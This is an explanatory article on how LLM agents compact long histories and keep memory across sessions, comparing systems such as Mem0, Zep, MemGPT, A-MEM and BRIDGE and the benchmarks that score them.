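A program can check a summary before the agent sees it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 26,881 entries in summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working in AppWorld. A separate model checked whether each entry had a source in the tool results or the previous summary. Nearly all the names, numbers and other exact identifiers had one, but 67.7% of the to-do items did not. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed because it acted on a specific summary entry. In one run, the user had asked it to reply to a friend with the movie titles the friend wanted. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title.

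An entry without a source can still be correct. Plans rarely come from a tool result, and Min and Chen did not count the user's request as a source because the agent still has it in full. An accurate restatement of the request therefore counts as unsupported.

Their remedy deletes every entry for which the judge finds no source and leaves the rest unchanged. It adds one inexpensive call per compaction. In tests with two models on AppWorld and OfficeBench, it raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9% compared with unchecked summaries. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna had solved 64.3% of tasks in all three attempts with unchecked summaries, compared with 78.6% with full context.

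For the login agent, the check would also have to accept users' later messages as sources. If the lead developer states the ban on local storage halfway through a session, no tool result contains it, so a check that accepts only tool results and earlier summaries could delete the one sentence that preserves the ban.

Other methods improve the instruction for writing summaries. ACON, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds tasks that an agent solves with its full history but fails with a summary, and compares the two runs to revise the instruction. Min and colleagues object that a failed run doesn't prove its summaries were bad, since agents also fail for other reasons, and that a successful run can include a bad summary that did no damage. Their method, TRACE, evaluates each compaction separately. It lets the agent continue from the same point with and without a candidate summary,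 ranks candidates by the extra errors and repeated calls over the next few actions, and uses the ranking to rewrite the instruction. An instruction tuned with MiniMax-M3 also worked with Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more AppWorld tasks with it than with full context.

Finally, a developer with access to a model's weights can train it to work with compaction. Rewarding the model for completed tasks gives only a weak signal, because a summary's effect is spread over many later steps. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a reward for summaries after which the model acts as it would have with the full history. If h is the full history, h̃ is the compacted one and π(a | h) is the probability that the model chooses the token a, they measure the difference at each token as

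Σₐ π(a | h̃) · ln( π(a | h̃) / π(a | h) ).

Suppose the login agent must choose between local storage and a secure cookie. With the full history, the agent gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. After a summary that omits the ban, it gives each 0.5. The difference is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51, and it would be zero if the summary had left the probabilities unchanged. RECAP adds up these differences over the agent's later actions and lowers the summary's reward by the total.

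It also trains the agent's actions. Each token the agent produces after compaction gets a score of ln(π(a | h) / π(a | h̃)), which is −1.61 for local storage in this example and +0.59 for the cookie. This teaches the model to act more as it would with its full history. This training can't restore a ban that the summary omits entirely, so good summaries still matter.

The researchers used RECAP to train Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per task. Compared with training on task success alone, RECAP raised accuracy by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark (about seven of 150 questions), and by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified (about 21 of 500 issues). The agents also made fewer tool calls and used fewer tokens. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), OpenAI also made compaction part of training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,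 and Cursor did the same for Composer.

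## How does an agent keep a memory between sessions?

Compaction lets an agent keep working through one long session, but the next session starts with an empty history. The simplest way to carry information over is for a program to save every message in a log and search it when a new request arrives. However, an abandoned rule can match the query as well as the current one does.

With persistent memory, an agent chooses what to write and can later change or remove an entry. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes memory through four operations: ingestion, revision, forgetting and retrieval. A program that searches a log needs only ingestion and retrieval.

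Automatic logging and notes written by the agent can work together. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a tool that lets coding agents from different companies share one history. The tool saves each visible message automatically and never edits it, while agents record decisions and tasks as separate entries, with reasons and links to the messages behind them. In June 2026, the log of the tool's own development had 570 entries, of which 562 were ordinary messages and at most eight were decisions or tasks.

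### One remark, step by step

Suppose that on 2 June the login agent proposes keeping the login token in the browser's local storage, and the lead developer answers, "No, never put it there. Use a secure cookie." *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that would process this exchange in several steps.

The first step is extraction. The developer's reply can't be understood on its own a month later, because "it" and "there" refer to an earlier message. Mem0 therefore gives a language model the new pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation, and asks it to write down facts worth keeping, such as "Login tokens go in a secure cookie, never in local storage." If the model writes no facts, the later steps have nothing to process.

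Next, the program turns the fact into a vector and fetches the ten most similar memories from the store. The model compares them with the new fact and picks one of four operations:

| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example in the login project |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No stored memory expresses the same fact | The store has nothing about tokens |
| Update | The new fact adds detail to a stored one | The store has "Login tokens go in a cookie", without "secure" |
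| Delete | The new fact contradicts a stored one | The store has "Login tokens go in local storage" |
| No change | The store already has the fact | The developer gave the same rule last week |

Here the model adds the fact, and the program indexes it by saving the text with its vector. In a later session, the program embeds the new request, searches the store and puts the closest memories in the prompt. Compared with a log of whole conversations, a store of short facts has fewer near-copies that the search could return by mistake. But a request for a "remember me" checkbox is still very unlike the rule, so the search may miss it.

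*Fortunate Recall* (2026) rebuilt a memory manager with these four operations, using GPT-4.1-mini, and ran it on 1,400 sessions with 40 simulated users. Of its 65,411 decisions, 89.3% were "no change", 7.8% added a memory, 1.7% updated one and 1.2% deleted one. The manager made about 47 decisions per session, and about five of them changed the store.

### A second remark that contradicts the first

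On 14 July, the developer tells the agent, "The mobile app can't read our cookies, so since last Friday the token goes in local storage after all." Mem0 extracts the new fact, and the search should return the old rule among the ten most similar memories. The model then deletes the old rule and adds the new one.

This keeps the store short and current, but it deletes the history. In August, the agent can't tell from its memory that the team ever used cookies, or when it stopped. If the model misread the remark, the agent can't recover the old rule from the store. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph, with people, places and things as points and relations as the lines between them. When a relation becomes outdated, this version marks it as invalid instead of deleting it.

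Zep, which Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, built on a graph program called Graphiti, goes further and gives each fact dates. It first saves the message itself, unchanged. A model then reads the message with the four before it, picks out the things it mentions (the login token, local storage, the mobile app) and writes facts that connect them. It uses the time of the message to turn "last Friday" into 10 July. Another model call compares the new fact with related facts in the graph. If two contradict each other over the same period, the program ends the older one at the moment the newer one began:

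| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login tokens go in a secure cookie | 2 June | 10 July | 2 June | 14 July |
| Login tokens go in local storage | 10 July | – | 14 July | – |

The first two dates record when a fact was true, and the last two record when the store held it as current. The difference matters if someone asks why the agent wrote cookie code on 12 July, when the team had already changed the rule but nobody had told the agent. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a user has moved and the system can still answer where they lived in February.

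At recall, Zep combines embedding search, BM25 and a search that follows the graph's edges, and shows the model each fact with the dates between which it held. Zep always gives priority to newer information, so a careless remark can mark a correct fact as outdated. Information can also be lost when the model turns each message into short facts. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 difficult cases, most of them about outdated or reworded facts. Graphiti passed 24% of cases on facts with a time limit, its best category, and one of 40 on statements that combined several facts. Stores that kept the raw text passed 82% to 100% in most categories. The test searched only the facts that Graphiti had written, although the system also keeps the original messages.

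A program can also wait until a query arrives to resolve contradictions in its memory. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites APEX-MEM, which does this and never edits its store, so a wrong guess at the time of writing can't erase anything. But the program has to repeat the work for every query, and the model can notice a conflict only if the search returns both the old and the new statement.

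### Paging, linked notes and plain files

In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design, the agent moves text in and out of its own context window. The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT divides the prompt into fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the prompt, one store holds every past message and another holds longer texts that the model chose to save.

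When the prompt fills a set share of the window, such as 70%, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of old messages and adds them to a running summary at the head of the queue. GPT-4's window was 8,192 tokens at the time, so the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens and a typical removal would free about 4,100. The model reads and writes its memory through function calls, and can make several in a row before it answers.

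In the login project, the agent could copy the June rule into its block of notes, which every later call would include. It could replace that line in July, and both remarks would remain in the message store. If the agent ignored the warning in June, the rule would survive only in the message store and perhaps in the summary, and the agent would need a reason to search for it. MemGPT later became the memory platform Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

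A-MEM, by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), is modeled on a researcher's box of linked index cards. For each exchange, a model writes a note containing the original text, the time, keywords, tags and a sentence of context. The program embeds all the text fields together, so a tag such as "persistent login" could help a search for "remember me" find the rule on tokens. The model then reads the most similar older notes, decides which to link to the new one, and may rewrite their keywords, tags and context. After reading the July note, for example, the model could add to the June note that the rule had changed. Rewriting a note overwrites its earlier description but keeps the original text. The published method does not delete contradicted notes, so a search may return both the old note and the one that contradicts it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code makes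 two model calls for each note it stores and none when it searches.

Coding agents mostly use plain files. Claude Code keeps its own notes in a folder, with one file per memory and an index that has a line for each. Only the index loads at the start of a session, and the model opens a note when it seems relevant. Because the June rule would have a line in the index, the agent would see it even when the user asks about a checkbox. The index is short, at 680 tokens in Anthropic's simulated session, compared with 1,800 for the project's instruction file.

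Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, decisions and deadlines that the code doesn't reveal, and places to look for information. The model skips anything it can work out from the code or that the instruction file already covers. When the index outgrows its limit, the program returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the next session won't load anything past the limit. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent can't read them.

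In July, the agent has to remember that an entry on tokens exists and edit it, because no separate program compares new notes with old ones. If the developer had also put the June rule in the instruction file, the next session would load both versions, and Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Claude Code has a command that searches the instruction files for contradictions and proposes edits. Each note also records when the model last changed it, which helps a reader judge whether it is still current.

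| Design | What it keeps | What it discards | Who revises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | Every message, and a few notes in the prompt | Lines the agent replaces in its notes | The agent, as it works |
| Mem0 | Short facts | The exact wording, and facts that newer ones contradict | A model, after each exchange |
| Zep | Every message, and dated facts, including retired ones | Nothing by design, although the facts may omit details | A model, as each message arrives |
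| A-MEM | Original text, descriptions and links | Earlier descriptions | A model, when it stores a new note |
| Plain files | Whatever the agent or a person wrote | Anything nobody wrote down, and overwritten lines | The agent or a person, at any time |

Notes don't reliably enforce rules in any of these designs. OpenAI's *Memories*, a documentation page, advises Codex users to keep mandatory rules in project documents and to use memories, which are off by default, only as an aid to recall. Anthropic also tells users that the model treats both instructions and notes as context, and that reliably blocking an action requires a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. For example, a team that must keep tokens out of local storage would write a hook that rejects code that stores them there.

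### Training a model to manage the memory

All these systems depend on a model choosing the right operation, and models sometimes choose the wrong one. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) describes a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treated the second remark as a contradiction and deleted the memory of Buddy. The developer's July remark could lead to the opposite mistake. If only the mobile app were moving to local storage, the manager should keep the ban for the website and add an exception for the app.

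Yan and colleagues trained the manager by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a reward. Labelling every operation as right or wrong would take too much work, so they judged operations by their effect on later answers. The manager changes the store, a second model answers a question from it, and the manager earns 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In one version of the training, the manager tries several operations for the same exchange, and each gets the score

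(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the manager tries four operations and only one leads to the correct answer. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful operation scores +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four succeed, the manager learns nothing about which to prefer.

The researchers then trained the answering model in the same way, to pick out the useful entries among 60 retrieved memories. They used only 152 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model gave the trained system 62.7 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for Mem0. Much of that gain did not depend on reinforcement learning, since a version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the reinforcement learning version scored 61.5 and the imitation version 61.1.

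Other groups trained different parts of the system. *MemFactory* (2026) describes RMM, which trains the reranker by rewarding it for selecting memories that the model cites. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) cites Mem-α, in which a trained agent builds the entire memory.

Researchers still disagree about what a good update is. Yan and colleagues' manager merges the two dogs into one entry, so the reader finds the number of dogs in one place. *Uni-Mem* (2026) instructs its manager to store each new fact separately and to update an entry only when that fact changes. *AtomMem* (2026) encourages its model to modify entries more often than it adds them. Separate entries are easier to correct one at a time, but a search has to find both dogs' entries before the reader can count the dogs.

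When rewards are based on answers, the manager also learns nothing from losing a fact that no training question depends on. For example, the ban on local storage matters mainly when the agent writes code, and questions about past conversations may never test whether the manager kept it.

### When an outdated memory is worse than none

Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve from memory, including mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found this in three agents with different tasks. Choosing carefully which memories to add and delete raised their success rates by about 10 percentage points on average compared with simpler policies.

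In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stored facts stop being true. They simulated an agent that chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tool worked. Each run had four phases of 40 tasks. Partway through, the correct tool changed without notice, and later changed back. The table shows the share of tasks solved during the reversal, averaged over 50 runs. The second version ran real tools on real data files.

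| Memory | Simulated tools | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Append-only (keep everything) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last write wins (a new success replaces the old entry) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA (retire contradicted entries) | 0.950 | 0.950 |

An agent that kept everything in memory did a third worse than one with no memory. A rule that replaced old entries didn't help either, because it saved only tools that had worked. The agent kept choosing the outdated tool, so it had no new success to save.

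TEPA gives each entry a key for its subject, such as the type of task and data, and a value, here the tool. It counts the observations that support the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The program retires an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. That test alone would be slow, because an entry with 40 confirmations would need 95 contradictions before q fell below 0.3. The program therefore also retires an entry when its success rate over recent outcomes drops below 0.34, once there are at least three, so one success in three is enough to retire it. Most of TEPA's errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before this second test took effect. Retired entries go to an archive, where searches don't find them but a person can inspect them. When the researchers switched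 off retirement and left the rest in place, the score fell to 0.211.

These figures measure only the memory rules, because a fixed program chose the tools. A language model might doubt an old entry. According to Zhou and colleagues, if a search returns the outdated entry with probability ξ and the model then follows it with probability η, the memory adds errors at a rate of at least ξη. The memory becomes worse than none when ξη exceeds the benefit of the entries that are still correct. For example, if the old token rule turns up in 80% of relevant requests and the model follows it in half of those, ξη is 40%. Retiring an entry reduces ξ to zero, while showing its dates, as Zep does, can lower only η.

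The results were weaker in a simulated test of changed user preferences. During the reversal, append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory scored 0.837, and a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them scored 0.872. Retiring old preferences prevented the harm seen with append-only memory, but over the whole test this version of TEPA did no better than no memory.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on 300 questions about facts that a long text had corrected. TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. Replacing the old entry is enough when someone states the new fact outright, as the developer did in July. TEPA's extra machinery helps when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

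All of this depends on recognising that two statements share a subject. If the June rule has the key "token storage" and the July remark has the key "mobile app", the program detects no conflict and keeps both active. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. A statement can also make an old fact obsolete without mentioning it. For example, if a developer announces that the team has dropped the browser version, the rule on browser storage no longer applies. The 2026 benchmark STALE tests such implicit conflicts. TEPA also failed on questions that need several linked facts (0.040, against 0.080 for append-only memory) and on the longest text (0.000 against 0.350).

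### Deleting what an agent has stored

A retired fact stays in an archive, where it can help explain why the agent acted as it did, but a user who pasted a password into a chat wants it deleted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information. Far fewer works deal with controlling it, recovering from errors or giving it up. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, and the researchers classified the works themselves.

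Ding and colleagues describe much of what systems call forgetting as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". The search stops returning the entry, but the text remains stored. Even real deletion can miss copies, because memory systems derive new text from old. In Zep, a password could remain in the saved message, in a fact derived from it and in model-written summaries of related entries. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes drawn from them until the user or the agent removes them. After that period, there may be no record left to check a note against.

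The survey identifies undoing a memory's effects as the rarest ability. If a false memory led an agent to change code or send a message, removing the memory doesn't reverse those actions. A system can find those actions only if it has recorded which memories influenced each one. Checking statements before storing them would prevent some of this damage, but few systems do so. These checks are more important because an outsider can plant text that an agent stores in one session and acts on in a much later one.

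## Which method best remembers a user's conversations?

Developers mostly compare memory systems on conversation benchmarks, in which a system processes a long record of chats and then answers questions about it. On these tests, a simple search over old conversations does about as well as far more elaborate memory systems, and a strong model that reads the full history often does better than both. On other tests, which measure whether an agent acts on what it remembers without a reminder, the best design depends on the task.

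### Three benchmarks and their questions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about a user's past chats, such as how many days passed between the user's visits to two museums. The researchers hid the evidence in chats about something else. For example, a simulated user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that they have just bought a car. The researchers then mixed these chats with unrelated ones until each history reached about 115,000 tokens in the common version, LongMemEval-S. The questions test whether a system can find a fact, combine information from several chats, keep up with changes in the user's information, reason about dates and admit when it doesn't know.

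*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 simulated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, with 20 questions each. It tests abilities that LongMemEval doesn't, such as following an earlier instruction and noticing that the user has contradicted themselves. In the login project, a contradiction question might ask whether the team has ever used secure cookies, after the developer has said both yes and no. A model grades each response against a list of points the answer should contain.

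Scores on BEAM are low. With the full history, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.239 out of 1 on the shortest conversations and 0.191 on those of a million tokens. It did better with only the five most similar exchanges, scoring 0.309 and 0.302. None of the four models scored above 0.06 on contradictions with any method.

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends memory testing from one user to a whole company. Its benchmark, EverMemBench, simulates a year of group chats about five projects, with about 845,000 tokens per project and 2,400 questions in all. One question asks which tool should run the automated tests for a new service. The right answer is GitHub Actions, because a policy change in January 2026 replaced the tool named in the old handbook. In another, a colleague wants a contract drafted at once with a 25% discount, and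 the agent should remember that such discounts need approval first.

The table shows the average share of correct answers on EverMemBench. MemOS, which manages memory roughly as an operating system does, scored highest of the four memory systems tested.

| Reader | Full context | Mem0 | Zep | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.4% | 37.1% | 40.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 42.4% |
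| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.6% | 52.1% | 54.9% | 59.3% |

The two weaker readers did slightly better with MemOS than with the full history, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 13 points lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that a memory system filters out noise that confuses a weak reader, but also discards clues a strong one could use.

The hardest questions required several linked messages, such as what task the owner of a finished task took on next. Gemini 3 Flash answered 26.5% of these correctly with the full history, 10.8% with MemOS, and 88.4% when it was given exactly the right messages. It could therefore do the reasoning, but it usually failed to find all the relevant messages in the full history, and the memory systems found even fewer of them.

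### Who reports the scores?

Many published scores come from people who built the system they are testing. Hu and colleagues work at EverMind, which develops its own memory system. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval for the system it introduces, 0.73 points ahead of Mastra, the next best, and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts published memory systems at 68% to 85%, and notes that every answer in LongMemEval is a fact someone stated in the chats.

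Other comparisons give lower scores and conflicting results for full context. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% on LongMemEval with the full history and 59.4% with Mem0. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), full context scored 22.2% on LongMemEval's S version, and A-MEM scored 47.4%. *HEAMS* (2026) compared six memory systems and found that keeping the memory in the prompt was best on LoCoMo, whose conversations are short, and worst on LongMemEval. On BEAM's conversations of 500,000 and a million tokens, keeping the memory in the prompt scored about 30%, against 44% to 60% for the other systems. According to the study, the top systems' scores are often so close that using another embedding model or retrieving a different number of memories could change their ranking.

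The choice of reader, the model that answers questions from the stored notes, can change a score by more than the gap between two leading systems. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu and colleagues changed only the models in one memory system. It scored 84.2% on LongMemEval-S when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the notes and answered the questions, 88.0% when Gemini 3 Flash answered from the same notes, and 91.0% when Gemini 3 Flash did both. A new system with a newer reader can therefore beat an older system without having a better memory.

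### A deliberately simple memory

Liu and colleagues built that system, BRIDGE, as a baseline that more complex designs should beat. It divides conversations into blocks of up to 2,000 tokens, usually one per chat session. A model writes a short note on each block after reading the previous ten notes. BRIDGE stores the note with the original text, searches by both word matching and embedding, and merges the two rankings. It then gives the answering model ten blocks in date order, three as original text and seven as notes. It has no graph and no step that retires old facts, and it needs one model call to store a block and one to answer a question.

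On LongMemEval-S, with GPT-4o as the reader, BRIDGE scored 1.4 points below EmergenceMem, the best previously reported system with that reader, and the margins of error overlapped. On BEAM's shortest conversations, with GPT-4.1 nano, BRIDGE scored 0.370 and LIGHT, Tavakoli and colleagues' own method, scored 0.345. BRIDGE's lead depends on putting events in order, one of the ten abilities BEAM tests, which Liu and colleagues scored differently. Without that ability, LIGHT leads 0.375 to 0.360. Liu and colleagues describe both results as parity.

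BRIDGE did better on EverMemBench, where it beat MemOS by 5.7 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3 points with Gemini 3 Flash, although it lost to MemOS on questions about linked messages and time spans. MemOS was the best of the benchmark's original baselines, but *RippleMem* (2026) reports that a newer system got the best results on seven of the nine question types, in a comparison that did not include BRIDGE.

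With Gemini 3 Flash, BRIDGE still trailed full context by 7.1 points, but it sent only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, about 1/154 of the full history. Prefix caching narrows the difference in cost. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, sending the full history costs about 15 times as much per question as sending BRIDGE's prompt. If cached input costs a twentieth of the normal price, the full history costs about 8 times as much.

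Removing part of BRIDGE can change its average score only slightly while greatly changing its accuracy on one type of question. When Liu and colleagues removed all original text and left only notes, the LongMemEval-S average fell by 5.8 points, but accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell from 98.2% to 67.9%. On EverMemBench's questions about changed rules, BRIDGE scored 52.2% with both word matching and embedding search, 73.9% with word matching alone and 36.1% with embeddings alone. Dropping the embedding search changed the overall EverMemBench score by less than two points, because losses on other questions offset the gain.

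### When does memory cost less than the full history?

BRIDGE keeps the original text, whereas a system that stores only extracted facts can't go back to it. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) measured how much accuracy a facts-only system loses, and how much money it saves, compared with models that read the full history. Their system used Mem0, with GPT-5 nano extracting the facts and GPT-5 mini answering from the 20 most similar ones.

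| Benchmark | Mem0, GPT-5 mini answers | Full context, GPT-5 mini | Full context, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 (personal preferences) | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

The extracted facts were about a 35th as long as the conversations and left out some details the questions needed. For the question about the two museums, Mem0 returned only the user's interest in art-themed day trips, without the dates, and the model answered zero days instead of seven. Another user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the memory still held the older number. The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2, since lasting preferences are easier to store as separate facts.

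The costs follow a simple pattern. Fact memory has a high starting cost, because a model must first read the whole conversation and extract the facts, but each question is then cheap. With full context, the first question pays the normal price for the history and later ones pay the cached price, here a tenth. For a history of 101,601 tokens, the costs of N questions in dollars are roughly

memory: 0.0437 + 0.0013 · N

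full context: 0.0265 + 0.0036 · (N − 1).

Memory becomes cheaper than full context at the tenth question. After 20 questions, memory has cost 7.0 cents and full context 9.5 cents, a saving of 26%. The break-even point is 13 questions for histories of 30,000 tokens and nine for histories of 500,000 tokens.

The break-even point depends heavily on three assumptions. Memory takes longer to break even, about 19 questions, if cached input costs a twentieth of the normal price. It takes about 20 if the memory system sends 6,000 tokens per question, as BRIDGE does, instead of Mem0's roughly 1,000, assuming that writing the notes costs the same as extracting facts. But if the questions come days apart, the cache will usually have expired, so full context costs 2.65 cents per question and memory is cheaper by the second question.

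Memory's lower price comes with fewer correct answers. At the accuracy measured on LongMemEval, 20 questions give about 9.8 correct answers with memory and 16.5 with full context. Memory then costs 0.71 cents per correct answer and full context 0.57 cents. With a warm cache, memory becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 36 questions.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested only Mem0, using a small, cheap model to extract the facts, so the accuracy gap may not hold for other memory systems. They also stored each conversation once, before asking any questions. In real use, the history grows between questions, and both methods have to process the new messages.

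### Requests that never mention the memory

All three benchmarks consist mainly of questions about the past, but users more often ask for new work and expect the agent to remember the rules, as with the "remember me" checkbox. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote five sets of tests, called probes, in which each request depends on a memory it never mentions.

| Probe | In the history | The request |
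|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The user says in passing that every public endpoint needs a rate limit | Add an endpoint for resetting passwords |
| Stated ban | The user says in passing that the team has banned `eval()`, which runs text as code | Calculate formulas that users type in |
| Shown style | Code from six sessions follows conventions that nobody states | Add an endpoint that cancels an order |
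| Shown procedure | The user handles four incidents with the same steps | List the steps for a new incident |
| Rule over several turns | The user says in passing that the agent should mention passport rules whenever travel comes up | Plan a trip abroad, then answer four follow-up messages |

A model graded whether the finished work followed the rule, the conventions or the steps. The memory systems were BRIDGE, Mem0, Graphiti (the graph program behind Zep) and LangMem (a library from the software company LangChain). LangMem stores separate facts and labels each one, for instance as a preference or a project constraint. All four systems used GPT-4.1 mini to write the answers. The last column gives results for GPT-5 with the full history and instructions to look for rules that apply.

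| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| Stated ban | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| Shown style | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| Shown procedure | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |
| Rule over several turns | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |

LangMem led the other memory systems on all the probes of stated rules, and BRIDGE led on both probes of patterns that the user had only demonstrated. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what each system stores. LangMem stores each rule as a separate entry, which is easy for the reader to notice. If the user never describes a procedure, there is no sentence to extract, so a fact extractor tends to miss it. BRIDGE's notes cover a whole session, so they preserve the order of the steps, but a rule becomes one remark among many.

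The differences remained when Liu and colleagues changed the reader model to Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen2.5-7B, and when they added scenarios from hospitals, law and finance, but their sizes are less certain. Over four runs, LangMem averaged 79% on stated rules and BRIDGE averaged 43%, a narrower gap than in the table. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, BRIDGE's lead over the next best system on procedures shrank from 33 points to 4.

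LangMem's lead on stated rules disappeared in the hardest version of that probe, where the history had 24 sessions instead of ten and the extra sessions covered topics close to the rule. LangMem passed 42.9% of the scenarios and BRIDGE 43.8%. Storing a rule as a separate entry seems to help mainly when the store has few similar entries. Real projects accumulate many, so the 80% is probably too optimistic for a store that has been in use for months.

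Each probe has only 20 scenarios, so one scenario changes the score for a stated rule by five points. Liu and colleagues don't interpret differences below about 15 points. A model wrote the scenarios, and the grader checked only whether the answer respected the memory, not the quality of the rest of the work.

### Why BRIDGE ignored a rule it had retrieved

In one scenario, a user dictating an outage report remarked that every public endpoint is supposed to have a rate limit. The user's final request was for a new password-reset endpoint. BRIDGE's reader wrote the endpoint without a limit and suggested one in the last line of its notes. With LangMem's entry in its prompt, the same model built the limit into the code.

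BRIDGE retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios, but this is limited evidence that it searches well. The histories had only ten sessions and BRIDGE retrieves ten blocks, so it could leave out very little. When the history had 24 sessions, it still found the rule in 19 and 17 of the 20 scenarios.

In 12 of BRIDGE's 13 failures on the original probe, the reader had the rule in the user's own words. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini all ten blocks as original text, which covered nearly the whole history, the pass rate rose by 13 points to only 50%.

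The researchers then added one model call, which read the retrieved notes and listed any standing instructions from the user. BRIDGE put this list at the top of the prompt and left the rest unchanged. In a separate run, the pass rate rose from 52.6% to 94.7%, or from 10 to 18 of the 19 scenarios the grader scored. As a control, the researchers used the extra call to write a general summary of the notes instead, and the pass rate was 40.0%. In the hardest version, BRIDGE passed 42.1% without the list, 78.9% with it and 66.7% with the general summary.

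The list separated the rules from everything else, and its heading told the reader to apply them even though the request did not mention them. The heading of the general summary had no such instruction. The experiment can't separate the effect of listing the rules from the effect of the instruction, although BRIDGE's standing prompt already told the reader to apply remembered rules.

This suggests that a memory system should give the login agent the ban on local storage as an instruction, separate from the retrieved conversations. The extra call doesn't need the user's request, because it lists every standing rule in the retrieved notes. The search must still retrieve the note containing the ban first.

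Sending each request to the better of LangMem and BRIDGE for that kind of task would raise the average over the five probes from 69.2%, LangMem's score, to 82.8%. But choosing between them would be hard, because whether a new endpoint depends on a stated rule or on a pattern in earlier code can't be told from the request. Models that tried to predict this from the request alone were right 49% to 61% of the time, and always guessing "rule" would have been right 60% of the time.

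### Memories that a model can recite but doesn't use

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separated recall from use by testing both on the same memory. They took 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users and wrote two tests for each. If the user has a pollen allergy, the "Know" test asks whether the user has any seasonal allergies, and the "Act" test asks for help planning a spring picnic. The answer passes the Act test if it takes the allergy into account in a way that the same model's answer without any memory does not. The utilisation rate is the share of remembered preferences that the model also acts on:

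utilisation = (passed both tests) / (passed the Know test).

When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o with the full history recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. When preferences came up as a side detail, for example in an email the user wanted polished, GPT-4o recalled only 37.2% and Gemini 56.1%. Across all the ways of expressing a preference, the best of the 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled.

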